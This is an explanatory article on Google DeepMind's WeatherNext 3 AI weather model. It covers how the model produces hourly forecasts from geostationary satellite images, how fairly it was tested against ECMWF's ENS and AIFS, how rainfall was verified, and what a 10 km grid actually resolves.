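The training score is calculated separately for each hour, so it doesn't require the six hours to form a smooth sequence. The hours within an outer step share one noise vector and one internal description of the weather, which helps keep them consistent. Jumps are most likely where one outer step ends and the next begins with a new noise vector. Rasp and colleagues found no noticeable jumps there in the hourly fields learned from analyses. The station head's forecasts do jump at these six-hourly boundaries, for example between hours 12 and 13, and the two satellite-based rain forecasts have similar jumps to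 some degree.

The difference probably arises because the network predicts the analysis-based fields as changes from a six-hourly map, which links neighbouring outer steps, while the station head has no such link. The 5 km forecasts are still a good choice for estimating the chance of frost at 05:00, because the jumps largely disappear from ensemble statistics. Estimating how many hours in a row will stay below freezing requires following each member through the night, and the 10 km temperatures are safer for that.

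### What became hourly, and what did not

WeatherNext 2's second network provided 13 hourly variables, including temperature, wind and sea-level pressure but not rain, according to Google's specifications. WeatherNext 2 could forecast 12 mm of rain between noon and 18:00, but not whether it would fall in one hour or over all six. For temperature and wind, WeatherNext 3 mainly simplifies how Google produces the hourly values. Its hourly forecasts of rain, dewpoint, cloud and sunshine are new.

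The six upper-air fields that WeatherNext 3 was trained to predict hourly, such as temperature at 500 hPa, are the same six that WeatherNext 2's second network provided. They do not include wind at 300 hPa, near the cruising altitude of airliners.

Rasp and colleagues do not explain this selection, but they may have wanted to limit the number of outputs. With only six of the 78 upper-air fields hourly, the network predicts 108 upper-air values per grid point in each pass, 78 for the end of the outer step and 30 for the hours before. If all 78 were hourly, it would predict 468. In training, Google also gave the hourly upper-air fields a weight of only 0.1, compared with 1 for six-hourly temperature and wind. For surface variables, the hourly and six-hourly values have equal weights.

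### Scoring the hours between analyses

Scoring an hourly forecast requires knowing the weather at each hour, but ECMWF produces an analysis only every six hours. For the hours in between, Rasp and colleagues treated ECMWF's own short forecasts as the truth and scored the first 48 hours of WeatherNext 3's surface forecasts against them. The resulting error curves rise in steps, with a sharp increase every six hours.

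The steps in the error curves come mostly from how the error is measured. Suppose a forecast starts from the midnight analysis. From 01:00 to 05:00, it is scored against an ECMWF forecast that started from the same analysis, and the two have had little time to diverge. At 06:00, it is scored against a new analysis that includes new observations, so the measured error jumps. The error then changes little until the next analysis at 12:00. Between the jumps, the curves partly measure how well WeatherNext 3 agrees with a physics-based forecast rather than how well it predicts the weather.

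The ENS curves have an additional spike every six hours because Google downloaded the temperature, dewpoint and 10 m wind for those hours from an archive that stores them at reduced resolution. For temperature, this adds roughly 0.02 °C to the error of ENS. WeatherNext 3's lead is generally much larger than that, so the spikes do not explain it.

Weather stations give a cleaner test, because a thermometer reading at 03:00 doesn't depend on any model. Rasp and colleagues also scored each of the first 48 hours against stations left out of training. The station head again had a substantially smaller error than the forecasts based on analyses alone.

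The first few hours matter little in practice in either test, because a forecast reaches users more than seven hours after its nominal start. By then, its first seven hourly maps describe the past. A 48-hour interim run covers slightly less than 41 future hours when it arrives.

### Why the newest analysis is hours old

An analysis of the atmosphere takes hours to produce. Under ECMWF's delivery schedule of May 2026, customers receive the 06:00 analysis at 11:40 and the 12:00 analysis at 17:40. The newest available analysis therefore describes the atmosphere as it was between 5 hours 40 minutes and 11 hours 40 minutes ago, which Rasp and colleagues round to between 6 and 12 hours.

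Most of the delay is deliberate, because observations made after 06:00 help establish the state of the atmosphere at 06:00, and some satellite data take hours to arrive. NWP SAF, a European programme that supports the use of satellite data in forecasting, describes ECMWF's schedule in *Use of AMVs in the ECMWF model*. ECMWF uses observations from three hours before the nominal time to 4 hours 25 minutes after it, and starts the forecast about five hours after the nominal time. It also makes a second, more complete analysis with observations from up to nine hours after the nominal time. This analysis comes too late for the current forecast but provides a better first guess for the next.

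An analysis uses observations made after its nominal time, so it is less out of date than that time suggests. Rasp and colleagues put the cutoff for these observations at three hours after the nominal time, but NWP SAF reports that ECMWF extended it in June 2019.

ECMWF accepts a longer delay than some other centres in exchange for more observations. The Met Office's main global forecast starts 2 hours 40 minutes after the nominal time, according to NWP SAF's *AMV usage in the Met Office NWP model* (2019). Germany's weather service, DWD, stops accepting observations for its main global forecast after 2 hours 20 minutes, according to NWP SAF's *Use of AMVs in the DWD model*. The 6 to 12 hours therefore apply to ECMWF, not to physics-based forecasting in general.

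### Satellite images for the missing hours

WeatherNext 3 fills the gap with images from geostationary satellites. They circle the Earth once a day above the equator, so they can observe the same area continuously. Google combines images from the American GOES, European Meteosat and Japanese Himawari satellites into one hourly mosaic on a 0.1° grid. The mosaic is ready about an hour after the images are taken.

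The mosaic has 11 channels, at wavelengths from 0.64 to 13.3 micrometres. The visible channels show sunlight reflected by clouds and the ground. Infrared channels also work at night and show how cold the cloud tops are, which indicates their height. Two channels, at 6.2 and 7.3 micrometres, respond to water vapour in the middle and upper atmosphere. WeatherNext 3's improvement over WeatherNext 2 is particularly large for humidity at those heights. Rasp and colleagues see this as a hint that the images help, but they report no version trained without images, and the two models differ in many other ways.

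Physics-based centres use the same satellites differently, tracking clouds from one image to the next to estimate the wind. NWP SAF reports that ECMWF thins these winds to one per box of 200 by 200 km, with 16 boxes stacked vertically. On WeatherNext 3's grid, an area of that size near the equator has about 320 points with 11 values each, or roughly 3,500 values per hourly mosaic.

Rasp and colleagues argue that analyses lose information by using such images only indirectly. The thinning supports their argument, but some centres also use the images directly. In its report to the World Meteorological Organization for 2017, DWD listed radiation measured by Meteosat's imager among the data in its global analysis, alongside satellite winds.

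The images also contain no pressure measurements, reveal little below thick cloud, and show high latitudes at a very slanted angle. ECMWF rejects winds from these satellites where the line of sight is more than 64° from the vertical. Directly north of a satellite, that limit is at a latitude of about 56°, roughly that of Edinburgh. Google may get useful information from farther north, but the hourly updates probably help less in the Arctic and Antarctic than in the tropics.

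### How an hourly start works

In an example from Rasp and colleagues, the newest mosaic at 14:00 UTC is from 13:00 and the newest ECMWF analysis is from 06:00. WeatherNext 3 uses the mosaics from 08:00 to 13:00 and ECMWF's two-hour forecast from 06:00, which describes the atmosphere at 08:00. The new forecast therefore nominally starts at 08:00. The other rows of the table follow the same rule.

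| Time now (UTC) | Latest six satellite mosaics | Starting state from ECMWF | Hours newer than the 06:00 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 06:00–11:00 | Analysis for 06:00 | 0 |
| 13:00 | 07:00–12:00 | 1-hour forecast for 07:00 | 1 |
| 14:00 | 08:00–13:00 | 2-hour forecast for 08:00 | 2 |
| 15:00 | 09:00–14:00 | 3-hour forecast for 09:00 | 3 |
| 16:00 | 10:00–15:00 | 4-hour forecast for 10:00 | 4 |
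| 17:00 | 11:00–16:00 | 5-hour forecast for 11:00 | 5 |

At 18:00 the analysis for 12:00 is available and the cycle begins again.

ECMWF calculated the starting states in the last five rows from the 06:00 analysis, so they contain no additional observations. All the new information about the weather comes from the image mosaics. Five of the six mosaics are later than the starting state, so the network has pictures of the clouds for most of the first six hours it predicts. If ECMWF's forecast puts a line of storms 100 km too far west, the images show where the storms are.

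From the second pass onwards, the network has no real images for the latest hours, so it uses its own predicted images instead. This lets information from the real images influence later steps.

Google also had to train the network to start forecasts at any hour. Its earlier models used ECMWF analyses for 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, whereas WeatherNext 3 also trained on the hours in between. Tropical cyclone records were not hourly, so Google interpolated them to get positions and wind speeds for every hour.

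### How much the refresh improves rain forecasts

Rasp and colleagues measured the benefit of hourly refreshes by comparing WeatherNext 3 with an identical model that started only at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. They scored hourly rain forecasts against IMERG, NASA's satellite-based product, and counted lead time from when a forecast would be available, assuming a seven-hour delay.

In one example, someone at 16:00 wants to know whether it will rain at 18:00. The newest hourly run started at 09:00, so it is forecasting nine hours ahead. With six-hourly starts, the newest run would be from 06:00 and would be forecasting twelve hours ahead.

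The advantage depends on the time of day. At 13:00 both models use the 06:00 run, so neither has an advantage. The gap then grows by one hour every hour until it reaches five hours at 18:00, and drops back to zero at 19:00. The average is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 6 = 2.5 hours, which Rasp and colleagues describe as roughly three.

The measured gain was two to three hours of lead time, mainly early in the forecast. With a gain of 2.5 hours, the hourly model would predict rain six hours ahead about as accurately as the six-hourly model predicts it three and a half hours ahead. The gain is close to the average difference in age, so an interim run seems to be about as good for rain as a main run of the same nominal age. This suggests that the satellite images are very useful for forecasting rain, because an interim run has no new analysis.

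One reason for caution is that IMERG is itself partly based on infrared satellite images. A model that takes in similar images may match IMERG more easily than it matches rain gauges, and the paper reports this experiment only against IMERG. The paper also gives no comparable figure for temperature or wind. Geostationary satellites observe clouds and rain best, so the gain for other variables could be smaller.

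Both versions used satellite images, so the experiment measures only the benefit of starting forecasts more often. It does not include any improvement the images bring to the main runs.

In daily use, the average advantage over six-hourly starts is almost exactly three hours, slightly larger than in the experiment, because main runs take 35 minutes longer to arrive than interim runs. The last interim run before each main run therefore stays the newest for 95 minutes instead of 60.

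Comparing the age of each model's newest observation is fairer than comparing nominal start times. The midnight ENS run can include observations up to 04:25. It is the latest available run from 06:40 until 12:40, so its newest observation is between 2 hours 15 minutes and 8 hours 15 minutes old while it is in use. The newest satellite image in WeatherNext 3's latest run is between 2 hours 10 minutes and 3 hours 45 minutes old. Just after an ENS release, the two models are about equally up to date, but ENS has many kinds of recent observations, while WeatherNext 3 has only recent satellite images. Five hours later, WeatherNext 3's newest data is much more recent than ENS's.

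### How often physics-based models start

Physics-based models usually produce four global forecasts a day, as those of ECMWF and the Met Office and the American GFS do. To start forecasts more often, a centre must also produce a new analysis each time, and the shorter interval leaves less time for observations to arrive.

Germany's global model, ICON, starts more often. NWP SAF lists eight analyses a day, one every three hours. DWD, Germany's weather service, reported to the WMO that in 2017 it ran full forecasts from the main times and 30-hour forecasts from 03, 09, 15 and 21 UTC. Google's schedule is similar, with short runs between the long main ones. DWD's AI model, AICON, also starts every three hours, on the same schedule as ICON according to the forecast website weather.us.

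GRAF, a physics-based global model from the American firm The Weather Company, has refreshed every hour since 2019 (Cipriani, 2024, *The Weather Company's Global High-Resolution Atmospheric Forecasting (GRAF) System*). At first the hourly version provided short-range rain forecasts, while a separate 72-hour version ran four times a day. The company later merged the two. GRAF produces hourly global forecasts for 72 hours ahead and runs on 840 graphics processors (Cipriani, Heeps and colleagues, *The Weather Company's Global High-Resolution Atmospheric Forecasting (GRAF) System*). It is therefore a counterexample to Google DeepMind's claim that WeatherNext 3 was the first global model with hourly forecasts, and a much earlier one than WindBorne's AI model.

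The Weather Company's *The latest GRAF® weather model improvements* (2025) gives GRAF's resolution as 4 km, but the fine grid covers only the continental United States and Europe. In the version that Cipriani describes, the grid elsewhere is about 15 km, coarser than WeatherNext 3's surface grid. GRAF does have finer time steps, with values every 15 minutes worldwide and every 5 minutes for the United States and Europe, according to The Weather Company's *Global High-Resolution Atmospheric Forecasting System (GRAF®)*. The company still plans to add an ensemble, whereas each hourly WeatherNext 3 run has 64 members. Rasp and colleagues did not test GRAF, so their paper doesn't show which of the two models forecasts the next day's rain better.

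| Model | Area | Method | New forecasts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | Global | Physics-based | 4 |
| Met Office global model | Global | Physics-based | 4 |
| ICON | Global | Physics-based | 8 |
| GRAF | Global | Physics-based | 24 |
| WeatherNext 3 | Global | AI | 24 |
| Met Office UKV | UK and surroundings | Physics-based | 24 |

Hourly starts are more common in regional models, which cover a smaller area and can wait for fewer observations. The Met Office's UKV model, with a grid of about 1.5 km in its finest part, makes a new analysis every hour. NWP SAF reports that the 09:00 run uses observations from 08:30 to 09:30 and starts at 09:45. At 09:45, the newest available WeatherNext 3 forecast contains satellite images up to 07:00. A British forecaster watching thunderstorms approach London over the next few hours therefore already has a physics-based model with a finer grid and more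 recent observations. WeatherNext 3's hourly refresh adds more in countries without such a model.

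## Are the finer forecasts more accurate than physics-based ones?

The finer forecasts are more accurate on average. In Google's tests, WeatherNext 3 had lower errors than ENS for surface weather, upper-air weather and rain at nearly all lead times beyond the first few hours. The finer grid explains part of its improvement over WeatherNext 2, but not the 10 km forecasts' lead over ENS, whose grid is just as fine. The size of the current lead is less certain because Google has not published a comparison with the newest version of ENS at full resolution, and few independent scores are available.

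### Scores against ECMWF's analysis

For the main test, Rasp and colleagues trained a version of WeatherNext 3 on data through 2023 and scored its 00 and 12 UTC forecasts throughout 2024. They calculated CRPS against ECMWF's operational analysis, using a 0.1° grid for surface variables and a 0.25° grid for the upper atmosphere.

WeatherNext 3 was more accurate than WeatherNext 2 on every surface variable that both models forecast, with the biggest improvement for temperature at 2 m. Its lead over the physics-based ENS was larger still. This implies that WeatherNext 2's 25 km forecasts, interpolated to 10 km, were generally already closer to the analysis than those of ENS, despite ENS's finer grid. WeatherNext 3 was also substantially better than ENS for dewpoint, cloud cover and sunshine, which WeatherNext 2 did not forecast.

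In the upper atmosphere, WeatherNext 3's medium-range error was roughly 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's. Both models use a 25 km grid there, so finer output does not explain the improvement. The improvement adds about six hours of lead time, so a 78-hour forecast is about as accurate as WeatherNext 2's 72-hour forecast. Forecasts have traditionally gained about one day of lead time per decade, and at that pace a six-hour gain would take two and a half years.

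The exceptions came early in the forecast, when WeatherNext 3 did no better than WeatherNext 2 for some variables at 6 hours, and occasionally at 12. Google's researchers do not know why. They point out that nobody uses a 6-hour forecast, because forecasts take about seven hours to reach users. That justifies ignoring the results for hour 6, but not for hour 12, which is still more than four hours away when a main run arrives.

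### How much of the improvement comes from the grid?

To score WeatherNext 2 on a 0.1° grid, Google had to estimate values between the model's own points, which adds error even to a perfect forecast. Suppose two neighbouring points lie on ridges at 2 °C and 4 °C, with a valley at 7 °C halfway between them. Interpolating between the ridges gives 3 °C for the valley, which is 4 °C too cold even though both ridge forecasts were right.

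Google's researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only the points that the two grids share. Multiples of 0.1° and 0.25° coincide every 0.5°, so the shared points lie on every fifth row and column of the finer grid. That leaves one point in 25, or about 260,000 worldwide. WeatherNext 2 has its own forecast at each of them, so it needs no interpolation.

WeatherNext 3's scores at these points were nearly the same as on the full grid. WeatherNext 2's scores improved, mostly for 2 m temperature and sea-level pressure at short lead times, but WeatherNext 3 still scored better. Rasp and colleagues conclude that WeatherNext 3's improvement over WeatherNext 2 comes from both higher resolution and better forecasting.

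This control removes the interpolation error but does not show what causes the remaining lead. WeatherNext 3 is a larger network, trained on more years of data, and it takes in satellite images. It also learned from 10 km maps, which may help it even at the shared points. For example, it might predict the wind near a narrow strait better because its input shows the strait. Isolating the effect of the grid would require comparing two versions of the model that differ only in their grid, and the paper does not include such a test.

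The comparison with ENS does not need this control. Google converted ENS surface forecasts from ECMWF's 9 km grid to the 0.1° grid, so the two models were compared at practically the same resolution. WeatherNext 3's lead there must come from predicting the weather better. In the upper atmosphere, it scored better than ENS despite using a coarser grid, although the scoring used 0.25° points, where the finer detail in ENS could help little.

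### What a score against the analysis can establish

The analysis is a convenient standard because it has a value for every grid point. In *Progress of AI-weather models over time*, a blog post on earlier AI models, Rasp described analyses as a solid standard for upper-air variables. He warned that the choice between analyses and observations matters more for surface temperature, and most for rain.

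Google scored WeatherNext 3 against the same analysis it had trained the model to predict, which gives the model an advantage. If the analysis is regularly 1 °C too warm over a forest, a network that reproduces this error gets a better score than one that predicts the true temperature. ENS shares some of this advantage, because ECMWF's own physics-based model supplies the first guess for the analysis. But Google trained WeatherNext 3 directly to minimise its CRPS against ECMWF data, which ECMWF did not do with ENS.

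The results for cloud and sunshine are the hardest to interpret because Google scored them against ECMWF's values, not ground or satellite measurements. An analysis describes a single moment and cannot contain a six-hour total of sunlight, so the reference totals presumably came from short ECMWF forecasts. The scores therefore show that WeatherNext 3 predicts ECMWF's later estimate of sunshine better than ENS does. They don't show how well it predicts the sunlight measured at a solar farm, which an operator would want to know.

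*RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI weather models on data from 2025, using operational analyses and readings from more than 10,000 stations. It found that the models' scores against reanalyses differed substantially from their performance under real conditions, particularly for extreme events such as heatwaves and cold surges.

In Google's own tests against station readings, the temperature error of WeatherNext 3's station head in 2024 was up to 40% lower than that of ENS corrected only for height. The 10 km temperature forecasts also did well, although Google did not train them on station readings. WeatherNext 3's lead therefore does not come only from copying the analysis.

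### Wind at weather stations and in cyclones

For wind at 10 m, WeatherNext 3's CRPS against station readings was 5% lower at short lead times, a much smaller improvement than for temperature. One reason is that Google did not train the station head on wind, so the forecast comes from the 10 km grid and cannot adapt to a particular station's surroundings.

Another reason is noise in the measurements. A row of trees or a hangar can slow the wind at one instrument without affecting the average over a 10 km grid box. Even a perfect forecast for the box would then differ from the reading. In Google's test, this background error was large compared with the growth in error from the first day to the fifteenth, so a real improvement in the forecast changes the score only slightly.

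Google compared WeatherNext 3's tropical cyclone forecasts only with those of WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 3 had slightly smaller errors in storm position and maximum wind, and it reduced errors in the extent of strong winds more clearly at one to three days ahead. The nearest comparison with a physics-based model is for AIFS, ECMWF's AI model. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS predicts the location and track of cyclones substantially better than the centre's physics-based model but tends to underestimate their strength.

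### Three measures of rainfall

Rain is harder to verify than temperature or wind because no instrument measures it accurately everywhere, so Rasp and colleagues used three sources of rainfall data with different weaknesses.

IMERG, NASA's precipitation dataset, combines microwave and infrared measurements from many satellites. The version in this test is also adjusted to match rain gauges. It covers the globe on a 0.1° grid, but satellites observe clouds and ice more directly than the rain reaching the ground.

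MRMS is an American product based mainly on ground radar and corrected with rain gauges. Its 0.01° grid is ten times finer than IMERG's, although Google used only every fifth point in each direction to save computation. Google's researchers also excluded places with poor radar coverage. They consider MRMS more accurate than IMERG, but in this test it covers only the contiguous United States.

Rain gauges measure rainfall directly and reliably, but they are unevenly distributed, and each one represents a single spot. A summer shower can soak one gauge and miss another 5 km away in the same grid box.

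Google did not score forecasts against PARDIG, its own rainfall estimate. PARDIG starts from measurements by the core satellite of the Global Precipitation Measurement mission, which carries a rain radar. The satellite covers only a narrow strip of the Earth at a time, so Google trained a separate network to predict its measurements from geostationary images, microwave data and ECMWF's weather maps. That network estimated the rain rate everywhere on a 0.1° grid every 15 minutes from 1999 onwards. Google trained WeatherNext 3 to forecast the resulting hourly totals.

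### How much better are the rain forecasts?

The next table shows the results for WeatherNext 3's PARDIG forecasts in 2024. The reductions are the largest that Google found relative to WeatherNext 2 and ENS, and all are for short lead times.

| Standard | Area | Rainfall total | CRPS reduction | Used to train WeatherNext 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG | Global | 6 h | Up to 60% | Yes |
| MRMS | Contiguous United States | 6 h | Up to 30% | No |
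| Rain gauges | Global but uneven | 24 h | Up to 10% | No |

The 60% figure overstates the improvement because IMERG is not an independent test. Google trained one of the model's three rain forecasts to predict IMERG. The PARDIG forecast comes from a separate output stage, but both forecasts share the main network, so training on IMERG can affect both. PARDIG and IMERG also use data from the same satellite mission. Neither ENS nor WeatherNext 2 was fitted to IMERG, so their forecasts will look too wet wherever IMERG regularly shows less rain than ECMWF's data.

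Scores against IMERG are a poor guide to which forecast is better, as Google's results for its two satellite-based forecasts show. The forecast trained on IMERG did better than the PARDIG forecast when both were scored against IMERG, but it did worse against American radar and about the same against 24-hour gauge totals.

The 10% for gauges probably understates the improvement, because rain at a gauge differs from the average over its grid box, and that difference adds to both models' errors. Suppose two models' errors for the box average are 1.0 mm and 0.6 mm, a reduction of 40%. If the difference added 1.0 mm to both, the errors would be 2.0 mm and 1.6 mm, a reduction of 20%. Real errors don't add up so simply, but the effect is similar. The gauge test also uses 24-hour totals, which don't show whether a model predicted rain at the right hour.

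The radar result is the most informative of the three for a 10 km forecast because the MRMS radar data are independent, cover whole areas and give six-hour totals. It supports a clear advantage for WeatherNext 3 of up to 30% at short lead times over the United States. It is unknown whether the advantage is similar over tropical Africa or Indonesia, where rain comes mostly from short-lived thunderstorms, because only IMERG satellite estimates and scattered gauges are available there.

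Google's benchmark page gives only the IMERG result, an error reduction of "up to 50%" relative to physics-based forecasts. It leaves out the smaller reductions measured against radar and gauges. Readers could easily take the figure to mean that the error in rain forecasts has halved.

The comparison at short lead times also favors WeatherNext 3. After starting, a physics-based model needs some hours to develop realistic clouds and rain, a phase meteorologists call spin-up. At 6 hours, the ENS members were much too similar to each other, which Rasp and colleagues attribute to this phase. If nobody uses a six-hour forecast, neither WeatherNext 3's large advantage at 6 hours nor its weak results there for other variables matters much.

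### Light rain, heavy rain and probabilities

CRPS combines all amounts of rain in one number. To find out where the improvement lies, Google's researchers also used the Brier score, which measures forecasts of a yes-or-no event, such as more than 1 mm of rain in six hours:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.56 if the event happens and 0.06 if it doesn't.

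The two scores are closely related, as ECMWF's *A hydrologist's guide to the CRPS* discusses. If BS(r) is the Brier score for rain above the amount r, then

CRPS = ∫ BS(r) dr

where the integral runs over all amounts from zero upwards. Most places are dry or have only light rain at any given time, so low thresholds usually contribute most to the total. A model can therefore greatly reduce its average CRPS by predicting better whether it will rain at all, even if it remains poor at predicting floods.

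Google tested rainfall thresholds of 0.2, 1 and 4 mm in six hours. WeatherNext 3 beat ENS and WeatherNext 2 at every threshold and lead time, whichever of the three sources of rain data was used to check the forecasts. The improvement was largest near the boundary between rain and no rain, which is useful for someone planning a harvest or a football match.

The highest threshold is only 4 mm in six hours, an average of about 0.7 mm an hour. A storm that floods a town can bring ten times as much. Rasp and colleagues stopped at 4 mm because successful forecasts of heavier rain are too rare to score reliably, and they leave extreme rainfall to future work.

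This reason is convincing for gauges and long lead times. It is less convincing for IMERG, whose grid has about 9.5 billion six-hour values in a year. If only one value in 10,000 exceeded a heavy-rain threshold, there would still be almost a million cases, although many would belong to the same storms. Scores that give extra weight to heavy rain also exist. Google's evaluation provides no good evidence that WeatherNext 3 predicts dangerous rainfall better than ENS does.

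Probabilities should also be reliable, meaning that if a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain on 100 occasions, it should rain on about 70 of them. For 1 mm of rain in six hours, WeatherNext 3's probabilities were more reliable than those of ENS and WeatherNext 2, which were overconfident, and they remained reliable for all 15 days. Google measured this against IMERG too, so part of the difference may again come from training. Weather services can correct overconfident probabilities with post-processing, which Google did not apply to ENS.

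### The live test in summer 2026

The second evaluation used forecasts from the models' operational feeds between 1 July and 11 August 2026, beginning the day after WeatherNext 3's training data ended. Two forecasts a day over six weeks makes 84, and successive forecasts often cover the same weather systems. The period also covers only one season. Small differences may therefore be due to chance.

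The main comparison was with the second version of AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble. In the first week of the forecasts, WeatherNext 3's upper-air CRPS was about 10% lower on average, and it scored better on every upper-air variable. Because both are AI models, this result is only indirect evidence of how WeatherNext 3 compares with physics-based models.

WeatherNext 3's lead at the surface was larger, but the scoring exaggerated it. ECMWF converts the starting data for AIFS ENS to a coarser grid, while Google converted its own data directly from ECMWF's fine grid. The AIFS ENS forecasts therefore started slightly different from the analysis that Google treated as the truth. These differences existed even at the shared 0.5° points, so the control that worked for WeatherNext 2 made little difference.

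When Rasp and colleagues instead scored AIFS ENS against its own starting data on a 0.25° grid, its errors fell substantially, but WeatherNext 3 was still better for most variables and lead times. The choice of analysis can therefore affect a ranking substantially, even when two analyses come from the same original data.

Comparisons with station readings avoid this difficulty. The station head was again substantially better than AIFS ENS for temperature and humidity. For wind, WeatherNext 3's 10 km forecasts had about 5% lower CRPS than the other models, the same improvement as in 2024. Because this small lead appeared in both periods, it is more likely to be real.

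NASA had no final IMERG data for the summer of 2026, so Google compared rain forecasts only with American radar and rain gauges. WeatherNext 3's PARDIG forecast had the lowest error against radar. Its PARDIG and IMERG forecasts were about equally good against gauges, and both were much better than AIFS ENS. AIFS ENS in turn did well against WeatherNext 2 and ENS. The radar results were noisy because they covered only one country for six weeks.

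### Were the tests fair to ENS?

ENS was at a serious disadvantage in the live test. Google took the ENS forecasts from ECMWF's open-data service, which provided them only at 0.25°, as Rasp and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore cannot show whether WeatherNext 3's 10 km surface forecasts are better than the 9 km forecasts that ECMWF's model produces.

The effect of the coarser data probably differs between variables. Google corrected temperatures for height, which removes part of the error at mountain stations, but this correction could not recover the sea breeze at a coastal station whose nearest points on the 25 km grid are inland. For rain, averaging over neighbouring points might slightly improve a score, because a sharp shower forecast in the wrong place counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it actually fell.

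The 2024 test used ENS at full resolution, but mostly in the version before the November 2024 upgrade. ECMWF says that upgrade brought the largest improvement in its forecast skill in over a decade. ECMWF's newsletter reports that the upgrade reduced the number of large temperature and wind errors in the northern extratropics by about 10%. Rain forecasts improved by only 0.5–1%, and dewpoint and cloud forecasts hardly changed.

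A 10% drop in the number of large errors does not mean a 10% lower CRPS, since most errors are not large. But WeatherNext 3's lead for wind is about 5%, so even a modest improvement in ENS could noticeably narrow it. The upgrade matters much less for the conclusions about rain.

ECMWF expected its next upgrade, Cycle 50r1, to substantially improve forecasts of rain, dewpoint and cloud. ENS has used that version since May 2026, including throughout Google's live test, but the test used only ENS's 0.25° data. Neither test compared WeatherNext 3 with the newest ENS at its full resolution, which would be the most relevant comparison.

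Some of the 2024 ENS forecasts came from TIGGE, an archive that researchers have used for 20 years to compare ensembles from different centres (Snell, 2026, *TIGGE at 20*). The archive's reduced resolution slightly raises the temperature error and adds about 0.02 m/s to the wind error at every sixth hour. Google's researchers describe the effect on wind as much smaller than WeatherNext 3's lead. But if the typical wind error is 1.1 m/s and the lead over ENS is 5%, the lead is 0.055 m/s, and the archive accounts for more than a third of it.

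Google used the fair CRPS only for ENS. This score estimates how an infinitely large ensemble would perform, so the three missing members did not put ENS at a disadvantage. WeatherNext 3 received the ordinary CRPS, which is higher than the fair one by a factor of 1 + 1/M for a well-calibrated ensemble of M members. With WeatherNext 3's 64 members, the difference is about 1.6%, which slightly favoured ENS because a lower CRPS is better.

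| Feature of Google's tests | Favours | Likely importance |
|---|---|---|
| ENS only at 0.25° in the 2026 test | WeatherNext 3 | Large near coasts and mountains |
| Older ENS version for most of 2024 | WeatherNext 3 | Moderate for temperature and wind |
| No correction of ENS with station readings | WeatherNext 3 | Large at weather stations |
| IMERG as the standard for rain | WeatherNext 3 | Large |
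| Reduced-resolution ENS archive | WeatherNext 3 | Small, except perhaps for wind |
| Fair CRPS for ENS, ordinary CRPS for WeatherNext 3 | ENS | Under 2% |

Google compared WeatherNext 3 with only one physics-based model, ECMWF's ENS. ECMWF leads other centres in medium-range forecasts of the upper atmosphere, but it acknowledges in its own evaluation that it does not generally lead for surface weather, especially at short range. WeatherNext 3's largest leads over ENS are for short-range surface weather, such as tomorrow's temperature or wind, where another centre's physics-based model might be more accurate than ENS.

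None of these objections is likely to reverse the overall result. ECMWF, which develops both kinds of model, reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based model for most surface and upper-air variables in the medium range. For rain, AIFS gains up to a day of lead time. If WeatherNext 3's upper-air error is 10% lower than that of AIFS ENS, it would be about 14% to 24% lower than that of the physics-based model (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 and 1 − 0.85 × 0.90). This estimate combines different periods, scores and model versions, but it does not depend on Google's treatment of ENS.

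### Independent evaluations since the release

On its benchmark page, Google cites live evaluations by Brightband, a company that develops AI weather forecasts, as independent support for calling WeatherNext 3 "the most advanced and accurate global weather model to date". Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* is a public leaderboard that ranks AI and physics-based models and updates their scores daily, using standard metrics and open software.

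Gear Live's *Google's WeatherNext 3 Redraws the Forecast Every Hour* (2026) confirmed the ranking on 4 September, reporting that Brightband's benchmarks page listed WeatherNext 3 as the new leader. But neither Gear Live nor Google's benchmark page gives the scores behind the ranking. Without them, readers cannot tell how far ahead of ENS the model was, for which variables, or whether the comparison used ENS at full resolution. Because the model ranked first one day after its public release, the ranking must also be based on forecasts from before the release, which probably cover a short period.

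An accuracy ranking cannot show that a model is the most "advanced", either. Google's *Benefits and limitations* claims more carefully that WeatherNext 3 outperforms leading physics-based systems "across the majority of variables, lead times, and pressure levels". Google's published results support that claim well.

Gear Live points out that the leaderboard measures routine accuracy and that Brightband evaluates extreme weather separately. Slides in the National Academies' *Verification of AI models in Operational Centers* (2025) describe a benchmark for this purpose, Extreme Weather Bench, which compares AI and physics-based models on the same set of cases. Google cites no results from it for WeatherNext 3. A high average score does not guarantee accurate forecasts of extreme weather. Gear Live describes a 2026 study, led by Zhongwei Zhang, in which three older AI models underestimated the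 frequency and intensity of record heat, cold and wind compared with ECMWF's physics-based forecast.

Other public comparisons do not yet test WeatherNext 3's finer forecasts. The *Global Weather Model Leaderboard* (2026), which the developer VIDRAFT presented in November, scores daily forecasts for 24 cities on six continents. It covers physics-based models from ECMWF, the United States, Germany, Japan and Canada and several AI models, but not WeatherNext 3. It also checks forecasts against ERA5, so it would be a poor test of 5 or 10 km detail even if it included WeatherNext 3. ECMWF's live competition for AI forecasts covers the third and fourth weeks ahead, beyond WeatherNext 3's 15-day range.

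ECMWF and the national weather services do not appear to have published any evaluation of WeatherNext 3 as of early December 2026. The model had been public for three months by then, a period that did not include a complete northern winter.

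## Does a 10 km grid mean that 10 km weather is resolved?

A 10 km grid does not mean that 10 km weather is resolved. ECMWF's physics-based model has a 9 km grid, but it probably represents wind variations fully only at wavelengths of about 70 km or longer. WeatherNext 3 is unlikely to do better for wind, because it was trained on ECMWF's data, and it may do worse for small features that move. The smallest scale it resolves is not yet known, because Rasp and colleagues published no energy spectra. They do report unrealistic patterns in individual ensemble members, which matter much more for some uses than for others.

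### What the 9 km physics-based model resolves

An energy spectrum shows how much of the wind's energy is at each wavelength. Skamarock's 2004 paper *Evaluating mesoscale NWP models using kinetic energy spectra* compared spectra from WRF, an American regional model, with observed spectra. The model had too little energy at wavelengths shorter than about seven grid spacings, which would be about 63 km on a 9 km grid.

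ECMWF ran a similar test on its own model. *Effective spectral resolution of ECMWF atmospheric forecast models* (Abdalla, 2013) compared forecasts with a year of ocean wind speeds measured by satellite radar. ECMWF did not use these winds in its analyses, so they were an independent standard. The forecasts had as much energy as the measurements down to a wavelength of about eight grid spacings, and less at shorter wavelengths.

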